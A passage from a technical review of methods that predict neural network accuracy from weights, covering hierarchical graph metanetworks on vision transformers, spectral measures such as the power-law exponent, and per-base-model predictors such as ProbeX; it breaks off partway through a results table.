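It also has a stricter requirement for the target, which must be either something the matrix-product GMN can represent exactly or a smooth function of the network's outputs on a fixed, finite list of inputs. The average loss on a test set meets this requirement, but accuracy strictly does not, because it jumps whenever an answer flips between right and wrong.

Neither theorem gives a minimum width, so they don't guarantee that 16 channels are enough. Both concern fully connected networks, whereas the accuracy experiments used convolutional ones. A small gap also doesn't imply a good predictor, since one that is equally bad at every width has a gap of zero. The theorems explain why a flat curve is possible, and the experiments provide the evidence that the predictors are accurate.

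### Conditions that real model families rarely meet

The theorems require networks of every width to share the same data, loss, optimiser and depth, and to draw their hyperparameters from the same distribution. Ma and colleagues list several common practices that this rules out:

- training wider networks for longer;
- retuning the learning rate for each width;
- stopping a run when its validation score peaks, or restarting it after it diverges;
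- switching to another optimiser or data pipeline for the larger networks.

They consider the last exclusion mild, because a predictor has little basis for judging networks from an unrelated training process. They leave changes in depth to future work.

Developers often use something like μP. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes it as widely adopted in the pretraining of language models. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) trained a family of language models under both SP and μP. The SP models scattered widely around their common scaling law. For the μP models, the team tuned the learning rate on a model with 40 million weights and kept that setting at every size.

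Training length is a bigger obstacle. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its language models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion weights on 2, 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens (pieces of text or images), respectively. The largest model had seven times as much training data as the smallest, which violates the theorems' conditions under any parameterization.

μP doesn't remove this problem. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that μP carries the best peak learning rate from one width to another, but that longer runs still favour smaller rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which hyperparameter transfer under μP works mainly early in training and needs changes to weight decay to last longer. The results of Vyas and colleagues also suggest that long training on hard tasks is where narrow and wide networks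 differ most.

Model families tend to grow in depth as well as width, and developers have extended their training rules to match. *Don't be lazy* (2025) introduces CompleteP, a parameterization that carries hyperparameters across depth, and Meta says the settings for its Llama 4 models transfer across width, depth, batch size and number of training tokens. Such rules make it easier to train a deeper model well, but they don't show that a predictor trained on shallower models would work on the deeper model's weights.

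A released family also contains only a few models, whereas these predictors learned from thousands of networks of one width. The conditions fit a hyperparameter search much better, since researchers there train many narrow networks of one depth for a fixed number of steps to learn which settings will work in a wide one. But μP already lets them copy the best settings without a metanetwork. To be worth using in such a search, a predictor would have to beat the hyperparameter ranking by a clear margin.

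## Vision transformers larger than any seen in training, and from an unseen pretraining run

Ma and colleagues' steady scores come from small networks that all started from random weights and were trained with the same recipe. In November 2026, Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested weight-based predictors on vision transformers they had fine-tuned from pretrained base models. One test used networks larger than any in the training set, and another used networks fine-tuned from a base model not seen in training. Every predictor, including the one the group had designed for large inputs, did far worse in both tests than on the kinds of network seen in training.

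### Why a large transformer needs a coarser graph

A flat graph metanetwork (GMN), which passes all its messages between individual neurons, has to store the features of every edge for every round during training, because the updates to its own parameters depend on them. If the input network has $L$ layers of $d$ neurons, and the GMN has $K$ rounds and $w$ features per edge, the memory grows in proportion to

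$$L\,d^2\,K\,w .$$

The networks in the group's main vision transformer zoo have 21.7 million weights each. The graph of one network has 46,951 nodes and 19.8 million edges, fewer edges than weights because each query weight shares an edge with the matching key weight. In training, one round of message passing used 51.8 GiB of memory, and a second round did not fit on a 64 GB GPU. The most distant nodes in this graph are 27 edges apart, so a GMN limited to one round cannot combine information from the first and last layers before its readout.

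The group's hierarchical graph metanetwork (H-GMN) does only one round at this level of detail and the rest on much smaller graphs:

1. It passes messages once between neurons.
2. It pools the neurons of each attention head into a few nodes and each weight matrix into a single edge, using the mean, maximum and standard deviation of their features. This leaves 208 nodes and 363 edges.
3. It passes messages between these nodes, then pools the heads of each layer, which leaves 88 nodes and 123 edges.
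4. It passes messages between layers and turns the result into a predicted accuracy.

ResNets have no attention heads, so the second pooling step merges the layers of each residual block instead. The two pooling steps reduce a ResNet-18 from 10,125 nodes to 43 and then to 10. The pooling respects permutation symmetry. Attention heads are also interchangeable, and H-GMN treats them alike until it pools them.

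With $k_1$ rounds between neurons and $k_2$ rounds on a layer graph, using $w_1$ and $w_2$ features, the memory is proportional to

$$L\,d^2\,(k_1+1)\,w_1+L\,k_2\,w_2 .$$

Only the first term contains $d^2$, so extra rounds between layers add almost nothing to the sum. On ResNet-18s, memory use stayed nearly constant up to 17 rounds in total, whereas the flat GMN ran out of memory after three.

A version that uses less memory replaces the round between neurons with a row-column layer, which updates each weight's features from their current values and from the averages over the weight's row, column and whole matrix. This version needs 13.2 GiB for the transformer on which the flat GMN needs 51.8 GiB. On one 64 GB processor, the flat GMN could train on transformers of up to about 22 million weights, and the row-column H-GMN could train on one of 86 million.

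On new fine-tuning runs from the zoo of 21.7-million-weight transformers, H-GMN outperformed both the flat GMN and the layer-statistics predictor (StatNN). A version with no more parameters than the flat GMN reached τ = 0.936, against 0.804 for the flat GMN and 0.877 for StatNN, so size doesn't explain its advantage. The advantage probably comes from letting distant layers exchange information. In a test of this on tiny transformers of about 20,000 weights, where memory isn't a constraint, increasing the flat GMN's message-passing rounds from two to eight raised its τ from 0.856 to 0.916, about the same as H-GMN's 0.919, but training took 8.1 hours instead of 3.5.

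### Doing without the neurons

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also trained an H-GMN with no message passing between neurons at all. It computes features for each weight and bias separately, pools them by layer, and then passes messages only between layers and blocks. On the ResNet-18 zoo this made no difference:

| Share of training networks used | H-GMN, τ | H-GMN without the neuron-level round, τ |
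|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 0.881 | 0.882 |
| 100% | 0.893 | 0.898 |

The reduced version doesn't encode which neuron in one layer connects to which neuron in the next, so it can't determine what function the network computes. In this zoo, then, a network's accuracy can be predicted from the distribution of weights within each layer and how the layers compare with one another. StatNN also uses such distributions, but its τ with 10% of the training networks was only 0.677. The group attributes the gap to message passing between layers. Some of it may come from the pooled features, which are learned in H-GMN but fixed in StatNN.

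The result is encouraging for reducing compute, because the neuron-level round uses the most, but it is less encouraging for transfer. Weight distributions depend on the starting point and training recipe as well as on how good the network is, so there is little reason to expect a predictor that relies on them to work when the starting point or recipe changes. The ablation covered only new ResNet-18 runs from the same zoo, so it doesn't show whether neuron-level detail would help on unfamiliar networks.

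### Cutting transformers of many sizes from eight base models

To vary size without also varying the pretraining, the group cut smaller networks out of eight public ViT-B base models, each with 85.9 million weights.

The idea comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), who in *Initializing Models with Larger Ones* initialize a small network with a subset of a large one's weights. They keep the first few blocks and choose the same channels in every weight matrix, which preserves the connections between the neurons they keep. On CIFAR-100, a transformer with 5 million weights taken from one with 22 million reached 81.4%, compared with 72.3% from random initialization and 77.4% when they chose the channels separately for each matrix. Xu, Chen and colleagues usually took evenly spaced channels, whereas Kalogeropoulos and colleagues kept the channels, attention heads and hidden units with the largest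 weights.

Their networks are 192 to 768 channels wide and 6 to 12 blocks deep, and the hidden layer in each block is two, three or four times as wide as the network. From the 210 possible architectures, they sampled 59 with 2.0 to 48.4 million weights and added all nine with more than 60 million. They fine-tuned each of the 59 smaller architectures 16 times on CIFAR-100 and each of the nine larger ones eight times, varying the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and batch size. All eight base models are equally represented at every size.

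The predictors were trained on 53 of the smaller architectures. The other six, with 2.4 to 33.5 million weights, test transfer to new architectures of familiar size, and the nine large ones test transfer to larger networks. The smaller architectures were limited to 48.4 million weights because training the flat GMN on anything bigger needed far more computing power.

### The test on larger networks

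The large test networks have 60.3 to 85.9 million weights, 1.2 to 1.8 times as many as the largest training network. The group also scored the networks up to 1.5 times that size separately. The H-GMN used here is the row-column version.

| Predictor | New architectures of familiar size, τ | R² | Up to 1.5 times the largest training size, τ | R² | All larger networks, τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
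| StatNN | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.481 | −0.481 | 0.445 | −1.112 |
| Flat GMN | 0.577 | 0.491 | 0.223 | −1.286 | 0.079 | −2.444 |
| H-GMN | 0.849 | 0.941 | 0.324 | 0.497 | 0.207 | 0.046 |

At sizes seen in training, H-GMN is clearly the best predictor, and its R² is high enough that the predicted accuracies are close to the true ones. On the larger networks it orders 60% of pairs correctly, against 72% for StatNN and 54% for the flat GMN. The 360 test networks are five checkpoints from each of 72 runs, so the scores are less certain than they would be with 360 independent networks. If each run counts as one network, the τ of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the flat GMN's τ of 0.079 is no evidence that it can rank these networks. H-GMN's τ of 0.207 probably reflects a real but weak ability to do so.

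StatNN and H-GMN fail in different ways. Let $\rho$ be the linear correlation between predicted and true accuracies, $r$ the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true accuracies, and $b$ the average error in units of the latter. The definition of R² then gives

$$R^2=2\rho r-r^2-b^2 .$$

H-GMN systematically underestimates the accuracy of the largest networks, so $b$ is large although $r$ stays close to 1. Shifting all the predictions up by the same amount would correct this part of the error without changing the ranking.

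StatNN's predictions vary too much, so $r$ is large. Even with no average error, R² is negative when $r$ exceeds $2\rho$. For bell-shaped data, a τ of 0.445 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. An R² of −1.112 would then mean that StatNN's predictions were spread almost twice as widely as the true accuracies. Shrinking the predictions towards their mean would help.

H-GMN reaches an R² of 0.497 on the smaller of the large networks, but a τ of only 0.324. Since R² cannot exceed $\rho^2$, the correlation must be at least 0.70, which for normally distributed data would correspond to a τ of about 0.5. The τ is probably lower because a few networks are much less accurate than the rest. H-GMN seems to identify these, which raises R², but to order the many good networks poorly. Someone choosing among good large transformers would therefore do better with StatNN, despite its negative R².

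### What changes along with size

The large networks are much more accurate than the training networks, with a mean accuracy of 0.83 against 0.55, and 64% of them are more accurate than every test network of familiar size. The predictors therefore had to handle unfamiliar sizes and unfamiliar accuracies at once, and unfamiliar accuracies alone would be expected to make H-GMN under-predict. A cleaner test would score the predictors only on large networks whose accuracy lies within the range of the smaller ones, but the group doesn't report one.

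The group made the smaller networks by cutting down base models, which adds another confound. The smallest architecture keeps a quarter of the base model's channels and half of its blocks, while the largest is the complete base model. Larger networks therefore keep more of the pretrained network, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy. Because the group kept the parts with the largest weights, the smaller networks also probably start with larger weights on average than their base models. That alone would make StatNN's inputs change with size. Separately pretrained networks of different sizes would not show the same pattern.

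The predictors lost most of their ability to rank the large networks, even though the test was easier in one respect than it might have been. The large networks were cut from the same eight base models as the training networks, and a small network shares most of its starting weights with a larger one cut from the same base model.

By contrast, the best predictors of Ma and colleagues kept their scores on networks with hundreds of times as many weights. But their networks varied only in width and were trained with a recipe designed to make different widths comparable. The transformers vary in width, depth and the relative size of their hidden layers, and their recipe doesn't adjust to size. H-GMN also lacks the rescaling of weights by layer width that makes a GMN's predictions consistent across widths. Nobody has tried the two approaches on the same zoo, so it is unclear how much each difference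 matters.

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues call the experiment a stress test and say that networks substantially larger than the training ones are outside the scope of their work. They claim that H-GMN can process large networks, and the memory measurements support this. With the row-column version, one could include the 86-million-weight transformers in the training set if enough of them exist.

### A base model absent from training

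The second test keeps the architecture and size fixed and changes the pretraining run. The group fine-tuned its 21.7-million-weight transformers from five base models. Three are public models pretrained with the same method on different images. The other two come from *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, for which Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) pretrained one kind of base model on labelled ImageNet photographs and another with a contrastive objective, which uses no labels.

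Kalogeropoulos and colleagues trained the predictors on networks fine-tuned from four base models and left out all 124 networks fine-tuned from the fifth, which was pretrained on labelled data. The table compares the average τ within each of the four base models seen in training, the τ on the one of those four with contrastive pretraining, and the scores on the base model that was left out.

| Predictor | Mean τ within a familiar base model | τ, contrastive base model (familiar) | τ, unseen base model | R², unseen base model |
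|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.600 | −0.092 | 0.003 | −0.048 |
| Flat GMN | 0.627 | 0.160 | 0.109 | −0.384 |
| H-GMN | 0.802 | 0.777 | 0.203 | −0.109 |

H-GMN's τ fell from an average of 0.802 within each familiar base model to 0.203 on the unseen one, so the share of pairs it put in the right order fell from 90% to 60%. Its τ over all the test networks from familiar base models was 0.885, but comparing that with 0.203 would overstate the fall, because the 0.885 is pooled over four base models and the 0.203 comes from one.

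On the unseen base, no predictor did better than always guessing the mean accuracy of its networks. StatNN's R² of −0.048 is the best of the three, but only because it predicted nearly the same accuracy for every network, and that accuracy happened to be close to the mean. If the linear correlation between its predictions and the true accuracies was about zero, as its τ suggests, the formula above gives $r^2+b^2\approx0.05$, so the spread of its predictions was at most about a fifth of the true spread.

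### How random splits hide the problem

With a random split, a predictor can raise its pooled score by learning which base models tend to produce accurate networks. In the zoo of Falk and colleagues, for example, the fine-tuned networks that did reasonably well averaged 78.9% on CIFAR-100 after pretraining with labels and 74.8% after contrastive pretraining. Scoring each base model separately removes this advantage.

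But even these separate scores come from base models whose other descendants are in the training set, and that makes the task much easier. Write the weights of a fine-tuned network as

$$W=B+\Delta ,$$

where $B$ is the base model and $\Delta$ the change made by fine-tuning. Networks from the same base have the same $B$ except for the new output layer, so the differences in their accuracy come almost entirely from $\Delta$. A predictor that has trained on many networks with that $B$ can learn what they look like on average and respond to small departures from it.

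$\Delta$ is small compared with the differences between base models. Falk and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between networks' weights. Their fine-tuned networks were on average 325 away from their own base model, while the base models were 2,753 away from one another. Networks fine-tuned with AdamW moved by 448 on average, and those fine-tuned with plain stochastic gradient descent by only 3.2. AdamW also gave clearly better accuracy in that zoo.

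This suggests a shortcut that would work only on familiar base models. A predictor that can tell how far a network has moved from its base can often infer which optimiser trained it, and the optimiser is a strong clue to its accuracy. With an unfamiliar base, the predictor has no starting point from which to measure the movement. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues used both optimisers in their zoo, with the same fine-tuning protocol, but they didn't test whether any predictor uses this shortcut.

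The raw distances exaggerate how unfamiliar a new base model is to these predictors. Two networks pretrained from different random seeds have their neurons in different orders, which makes the distance between them large even if they are otherwise alike. StatNN, the flat GMN and H-GMN all ignore neuron order. But some differences between base models don't depend on order. The contrastive base models of Falk and colleagues had a much larger overall weight norm than the ones with labelled pretraining (2,568 against 1,636), and their weight distributions had heavier tails. Such differences can affect any predictor that relies on the distribution of weights. *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (2026) reports a similar dependence among published foundation models, where the measure that best predicts robustness differs between groups of models.

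### One base model is a small sample

The group left out only one of its five base models, so the size of the drop could be specific to that model. The three public base models share a training method, and a predictor trained on two of them might do much better on the third than any of these predictors did on the one left out. Leaving out each of the five in turn would have shown how much the result varies.

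The group also doesn't report a control showing how well the predictors rank networks from the left-out base model when other networks from that base are in the training set. StatNN and the flat GMN did badly on the contrastive base model even though they had trained on its descendants, so some base models are hard for them even when familiar, and this may explain part of their failure on the left-out base. That explanation is less plausible for H-GMN, which did well on all four familiar base models.

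H-GMN's score of 0.777 on the contrastive base model also suggests a remedy. Although that base was pretrained with a different method from the three public ones, H-GMN learned to rank the networks fine-tuned from it using about 87 runs with known accuracies. Someone with a new base model could fine-tune it repeatedly, measure the accuracies and add those networks to the training set. How much this saves depends on how few runs are enough, and the group didn't vary the number. Methods that start from a known base model avoid part of the problem because they can compare each network directly with its base.

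## Spectral measures compared across published vision and language models

The predictors described so far were trained on networks with known accuracies, and most did worse on networks unlike those. Spectral measures need no training zoo. Researchers calculate a number from the singular values of a network's weight matrices, then check whether it tracks the reported accuracies of published networks. Such a measure cannot overfit to a training population, but the same number may not mean the same thing in different networks.

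Charles Martin co-wrote the main studies of these measures and develops WeightWatcher, the open-source tool that calculates them, so independent checks count for more.

### From singular values to a score

The singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ of a weight matrix $W$ are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. Write $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2$. (For a convolutional layer, the tool builds one matrix for each position in the filter.) Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, which *Nature Communications* published in 2021, compare several measures:

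- The log Frobenius norm is the logarithm of $\sum_i\lambda_i$, averaged over layers.
- The log spectral norm is the logarithm of the largest value, $\lambda_{\max}$, averaged over layers.
- The power-law exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly large values become rare. The tool fits the density $\rho(\lambda)\propto\lambda^{-\alpha}$ to all values above some cutoff $\lambda_{\min}$, and a small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail, with many values far above the typical one.
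- The weighted exponent combines the last two over $L$ layers:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\alpha_l\log_{10}\lambda_{\max,l}.$$

For a pure power law with $n$ values above the cutoff, the standard estimate is

$$\alpha=1+\frac{n}{\sum_{i}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{\min})}.$$

The tool tries different cutoffs and keeps the one with the smallest gap between the fitted and actual distributions.

Suppose a layer has singular values 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so that the $\lambda_i$ are 16, 4, 1, 1 and 1. With a cutoff of 1, $\alpha=1+5/(\ln16+\ln4)\approx2.20$, though a real fit needs far more than five values. The base-10 logarithm of $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1.20, so the weighted exponent is 2.20 × 1.20 ≈ 2.65. Doubling every weight makes each $\lambda_i$ four times as large, which leaves $\alpha$ at 2.20 but raises the weighted exponent to 3.98. If batch normalization follows the layer, it can cancel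 the doubling, as Han and colleagues point out for rescaling in general, so the network computes the same function with a weighted exponent 50% higher.

Norms therefore measure scale, and $\alpha$ measures shape. Classical learning theory suggests that smaller norms are associated with better generalization. Martin's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization predicts that generalization improves as $\alpha$ decreases to about 2.

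Reordering neurons leaves singular values unchanged, so it doesn't change any of these measures. Duplication widening, which makes $k_\ell$ copies of each neuron in layer $\ell$, multiplies every nonzero $\lambda_i$ of the layer by $k_\ell/k_{\ell-1}$ and adds only zeros. The exponent $\alpha$ doesn't change, and neither do the two log norms, because the factors cancel between the first layer and the last. The weighted exponent generally does change, since it multiplies each layer's logarithm by a different $\alpha$. These invariances don't guarantee similar values for separately trained networks of different widths.

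### Trends within one series of networks

Martin and his co-authors used networks that others had trained and published, along with their reported accuracies. They began with well-known families trained on ImageNet, whose members differ mainly in depth. The table gives the absolute value of Kendall's τ between each measure and accuracy. τ itself is always negative because lower values went with higher accuracy. The R² is recalibrated, meaning that it comes from a straight line fitted to the same networks.

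| Series | Networks | Log spectral norm, R² | Log spectral norm, τ | Weighted exponent, R² | Weighted exponent, τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, larger collection | 19 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These scores are high, but three of the four series are very small. A random ranking of four networks has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect. Depth is also a strong alternative explanation, since ordering the five standard ResNets by number of layers ranks them perfectly too. The row with 19 ResNets is the most informative, and the weighted exponent has a clear advantage there.

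Martin and colleagues then considered more than 400 vision networks and kept 211, from 17 architecture families. They fitted a separate line for each of 27 combinations of family and dataset. The preprint's averages are above 3 for both R² and τ, which is impossible, so the table below averages the τ values for the individual combinations. A positive τ means that lower values of the measure tend to go with lower test error.

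| Combinations | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 on ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 14 on smaller datasets | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| All 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

The weighted exponent is by far the best measure on ImageNet, but the plain Frobenius norm beats it by 0.2 on smaller datasets, and the two are equal over all 27 combinations. The weighted exponent has a negative τ for both families trained on a dataset of bird photographs. It is also less reliable for VGG than the first table suggests, with a τ of 0.42 and an R² of 0.27 on a collection of 12 VGG networks.

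The selection of networks probably makes all of these averages look better than they should. The group says it included only families whose measures correlated positively with test error, although some negative values remain in the detailed results. It also dropped one series because the norms showed no trend there, and removed two networks as outliers after looking at the plots.

Each combination had its own line, so the results don't show whether any measure can rank a VGG against a ResNet. Martin and colleagues advise caution about comparing very different architectures, and their layer-by-layer plots show why. In VGG networks, $\alpha$ rises from about 2 in the first layers to about 5 in the last convolutional layers. In the 152-layer ResNet it stays near 2 almost to the end, while in DenseNets it reaches about 8. The same average $\alpha$ can be good for one design and poor for another.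 These scores are therefore of little help in choosing from a public repository, where the candidates often have different designs.

### GPT and GPT-2

The group also compared OpenAI's first GPT language model with the smallest GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on more and better text. They treated the first GPT as a poorly trained model. The other GPT-2 models are larger and were trained on more data.

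| Model | Log spectral norm | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.72 | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 2.54 | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.58 | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 1.99 | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.92 | 7.17 |

Both measures fall as the models improve from GPT-2 medium to GPT-2 XL, as expected. But both are lower for the original GPT than for any of the four GPT-2 models, which incorrectly ranks it as the best. Martin and colleagues trace this to several GPT layers with unusually small spectral norms, an effect they call scale collapse. The small norms in that model were a symptom of poor training.

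The unweighted $\alpha$ ranks this pair correctly. It reaches 12 in some layers of GPT but never exceeds about 6 in GPT-2 small, which also has the lower average. But average $\alpha$ fails to order the larger models, with values of 3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL. Each measure therefore works on only half of the comparison. Choosing between them requires knowing in advance whether a model might be poorly trained, which is part of what the measure was supposed to reveal. The comparison also uses a general judgement of which models are better instead of a measured accuracy, and only one pair of models differs in data alone.

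### A contest where the trend reverses

Networks in a published series differ in depth, data and training recipe at once. The 2020 contest on predicting generalization allowed a more controlled test because it grouped networks by depth and varied the training settings within each group.

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 of the contest's networks. Of these, 96 were VGG-like networks for CIFAR-10, in six groups with 4 to 9 layers, and 54 were networks for SVHN, in four groups with 7 to 13 layers. Within a group, the networks differed in batch size, dropout and weight decay, and sometimes in the width of certain layers. The table gives τ between each measure and test accuracy, so a negative value now means that lower values of the measure go with higher accuracy.

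| Group | Layers | Log spectral norm | $\alpha$ | Weighted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0xx | 4 | 0.41 | −0.55 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 1xx | 5 | 0.73 | −0.48 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2xx | 5 | 0.73 | −0.52 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10, 5xx | 8 | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 6xx | 8 | 0.59 | −0.32 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 7xx | 9 | 0.61 | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| SVHN, 2xx | 13 | 0.01 | −0.74 | −0.75 |
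| SVHN, 6xx | 7 | 0.36 | −0.25 | −0.14 |
| SVHN, 9xx | 10 | 0.47 | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| SVHN, 10xx | 10 | 0.60 | −0.67 | −0.38 |

In every group, $\alpha$ falls as accuracy rises, as Martin's theory predicts. On average, it orders about 71% of model pairs correctly in the CIFAR-10 groups and 82% in the SVHN groups, a respectable result for a measure that isn't fitted to a zoo of trained models. The highest single score is less impressive than it looks because it comes from the SVHN 9xx group, whose settings allow only six combinations.

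When Martin and Mahoney pooled the four SVHN groups, the trend in $\alpha$ reversed, and higher $\alpha$ went with higher accuracy. The log spectral norm also reversed, rising with accuracy within each group (only barely in 2xx) but falling with accuracy across the pooled networks. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The CIFAR-10 groups showed no reversal.

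The paradox can occur even though the contest's organisers chose the hyperparameters and represented each one equally. rjohnson0186 (2020), in *Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning Forum*, agreed with another post which argued that this design ruled it out. A balanced design does stop the effect of one setting, such as dropout, from being confused with that of another, such as depth. But the organisers did not set $\alpha$, and depth can affect both $\alpha$ and accuracy. If deeper networks are more accurate and also have larger exponents, pooling networks of different depths will hide or reverse the relationship between $\alpha$ and accuracy at any one depth.

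Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale measures follow large architectural changes such as depth, while shape measures follow changes in training settings. They argue that the weighted exponent works on published models because it combines the two. On the SVHN networks, it does remove the reversal. On the CIFAR-10 networks, however, it loses the signal that $\alpha$ had on its own. Five of its six scores there are between −0.06 and 0.10, about what a random number would achieve, and the sixth is 0.70 in the wrong direction.

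A more basic problem with the log spectral norm is that its correlation with accuracy changes sign. Among published ImageNet families, a lower norm usually went with higher accuracy, but in all six CIFAR-10 groups a higher norm did. Martin and Mahoney note that this agrees with the odd behaviour of norms in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2020), an independent study that tested many measures on more than two thousand CIFAR-10 networks with systematically varied settings.

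Training accuracy would also have been a poor guide here, since networks with higher training accuracy tended to have lower test accuracy in four of the six CIFAR-10 groups. The layer-statistics predictor of Unterthiner and colleagues, which was trained on a model zoo and seemed to follow training accuracy on ResNets, might well have ranked the networks in these groups backwards. $\alpha$ ranked them in the right direction, which is some evidence that it measures more than how well a network fits its training data.

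### A theory of why the exponent should work

The work up to this point was empirical. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, try to derive the measures from statistical mechanics. They treat a trained layer as a "teacher" and consider random "student" matrices whose singular values follow the same kind of distribution. The quality of the layer is, roughly, how well such students agree with the teacher on average. For wide layers, the squared quality reduces to a sum over the values in the tail:

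$$\bar Q^2=\sum_i\int_{\lambda_{\min}}^{\lambda_i}R(z)\,dz ,$$

where $R$ is a function from random matrix theory, the R-transform, that encodes the distribution of the $\lambda_i$.

The theory also yields a new condition for an ideally trained layer. After a suitable rescaling, the product of the tail values should be 1, which means their logarithms sum to zero. For example, tail values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 meet this condition. Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer is ideal when it meets this condition and has $\alpha=2$.

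The step from the formula to the measures is much looser, because it requires choosing a model for $R$, and different choices give different measures. If $R$ is a constant $a$, the largest term gives $\bar Q^2\approx a\lambda_{\max}$. To get from there to $\alpha$, Martin and Hinrichs assume, only as an illustration, that $\log\lambda_{\max}$ is proportional to $1/\alpha$. If the real part of $R$ is instead $\kappa/z$, its integral is $\kappa\ln(\lambda/\lambda_{\min})$, and setting $\alpha=2\kappa$ gives something close to the weighted exponent. These arguments show how the measures could arise, but someone who didn't already know which measures to look for could have derived others.

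In this derivation a larger weighted exponent means a better layer, whereas in the earlier studies of published models a smaller one did. Martin and Hinrichs suggest that the earlier work left out a normalization, so that $\lambda_{\max}$ was below 1 and its logarithm negative, though they say they have not checked this rigorously. The explanation doesn't fit the GPT results, where the average log spectral norms are between 1.72 and 2.58. The earlier group also reports that $\lambda_{\max}$ is typically 10 to 100 in most GPT layers. Leaving out a division by $N$ makes $\lambda_{\max}$ larger, so the omission would not push it below 1.

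The main experiments use a small network trained on MNIST, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Martin and Hinrichs varied either the batch size, from 32 down to 1, or the learning rate, up to 32 times its default, and repeated each setting with five seeds. As the first layer's $\alpha$ fell towards 2, test error fell steadily. At the most extreme setting, $\alpha$ dropped below 2, and both training and test error jumped. The second layer's $\alpha$ came close to 2 without reaching it, and varied much more between seeds.

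A turning point at 2 is a sharper prediction than "smaller is better". But the experiments vary one training setting at a time in one architecture on one dataset, and $\alpha$ had already worked under those conditions in the contest. Martin and Hinrichs also report that their new condition and $\alpha$ agree well in large published models. They say they did not aim to predict the quality of these models and rely on the earlier studies for that.

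Martin and Hinrichs cite one outside group that found no power law in neural network weights, and they suspect that the group failed to fit the exponent and the cutoff together. They may be right, but the dispute shows how much the result depends on the fit. In their own example, a layer of a 19-layer VGG network, two cutoffs fit almost equally well but give visibly different slopes, and they say such near-ties are not uncommon. For transformers and other large models, they say the quality of the fit is often a better guide than $\alpha$ itself. This gives users another measure to consider, but there is no settled rule for choosing among them.

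## What can be read from the weights of large pretrained models

Large pretrained models combine the changes that made predictors less accurate in the earlier tests, and hardly anyone has thousands of these models with known accuracies. One workaround is to train the predictor only on networks fine-tuned from one base model and use it only on other networks from the same base, which gives up transfer between families.

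### One expert per base model

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, group networks into Model Trees, each consisting of a base model and every network fine-tuned from it, directly or through intermediate versions. To test whether trees matter, they trained two populations of 500 small ResNets. Each network learned 25 classes drawn at random from the same 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The networks in one population all started from a single network that had trained for one epoch on other classes, while those in the other each started from their own random weights.

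A linear classifier then predicted from the weights which 25 classes each network had learned. Its accuracy was 84.4% in the population with a common start and 50.2% in the other, about the 50% expected from guessing. Adding training networks from other trees lowered accuracy. With 350 training networks from one tree, accuracy on that tree was 84.4%, and it fell to 72.4% when 350 networks from each of three other trees were added.

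Permutation symmetry probably explains part of this. Networks that start from the same weights tend to keep their neurons in the same order, and a linear classifier cannot adjust to a different one. The experiment doesn't show how a predictor that ignores neuron order would perform, although H-GMN, which ignores it, also failed on an unseen base model.

A linear classifier also becomes impractical for large models, since it needs a coefficient for every weight and every output, often more than a billion in total for one layer. Horwitz and colleagues replaced it with ProbeX, which processes a single layer with weight matrix $X$ as follows:

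1. Multiply $X$ by 128 learned vectors $u_l$, called probes. If $X$ has the rows (0.2, −0.1, 0.4) and (0.7, −0.3, 0.5), the probe (1, 0, 1) gives the response (0.6, 1.2).
2. Shorten each response to 128 numbers with a shared matrix $V$, and set negative values to zero.
3. Multiply each shortened response by a small matrix $M_l$ that belongs to that probe, and add up the results.
4. Turn the sum into predictions with a final matrix $T$.

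In one formula, with $\sigma$ for setting negative values to zero,

$$y=T\sum_{l}M_l\,\sigma\!\left(V^{\top}Xu_l\right).$$

Training adjusts the probes and all the matrices together and takes less than ten minutes on a small GPU. ProbeX has 2.3 million parameters, compared with 59 to 105 million for the linear classifier on the same layers.

The main test used 1,000 networks fine-tuned from each of four base models: a ResNet-101 and three vision transformers of the same architecture, one pretrained with labels and two without (MAE and DINO). Each network had learned 50 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, and the predictor had to determine whether the network had learned each class. Each base model had its own ProbeX, trained on 70% of its networks and tested on 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

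| Predictor | ResNet-101 | Transformer, labels | Transformer, MAE | Transformer, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 63.1 | 52.2 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Linear classifier | 71.3 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 61.4 |
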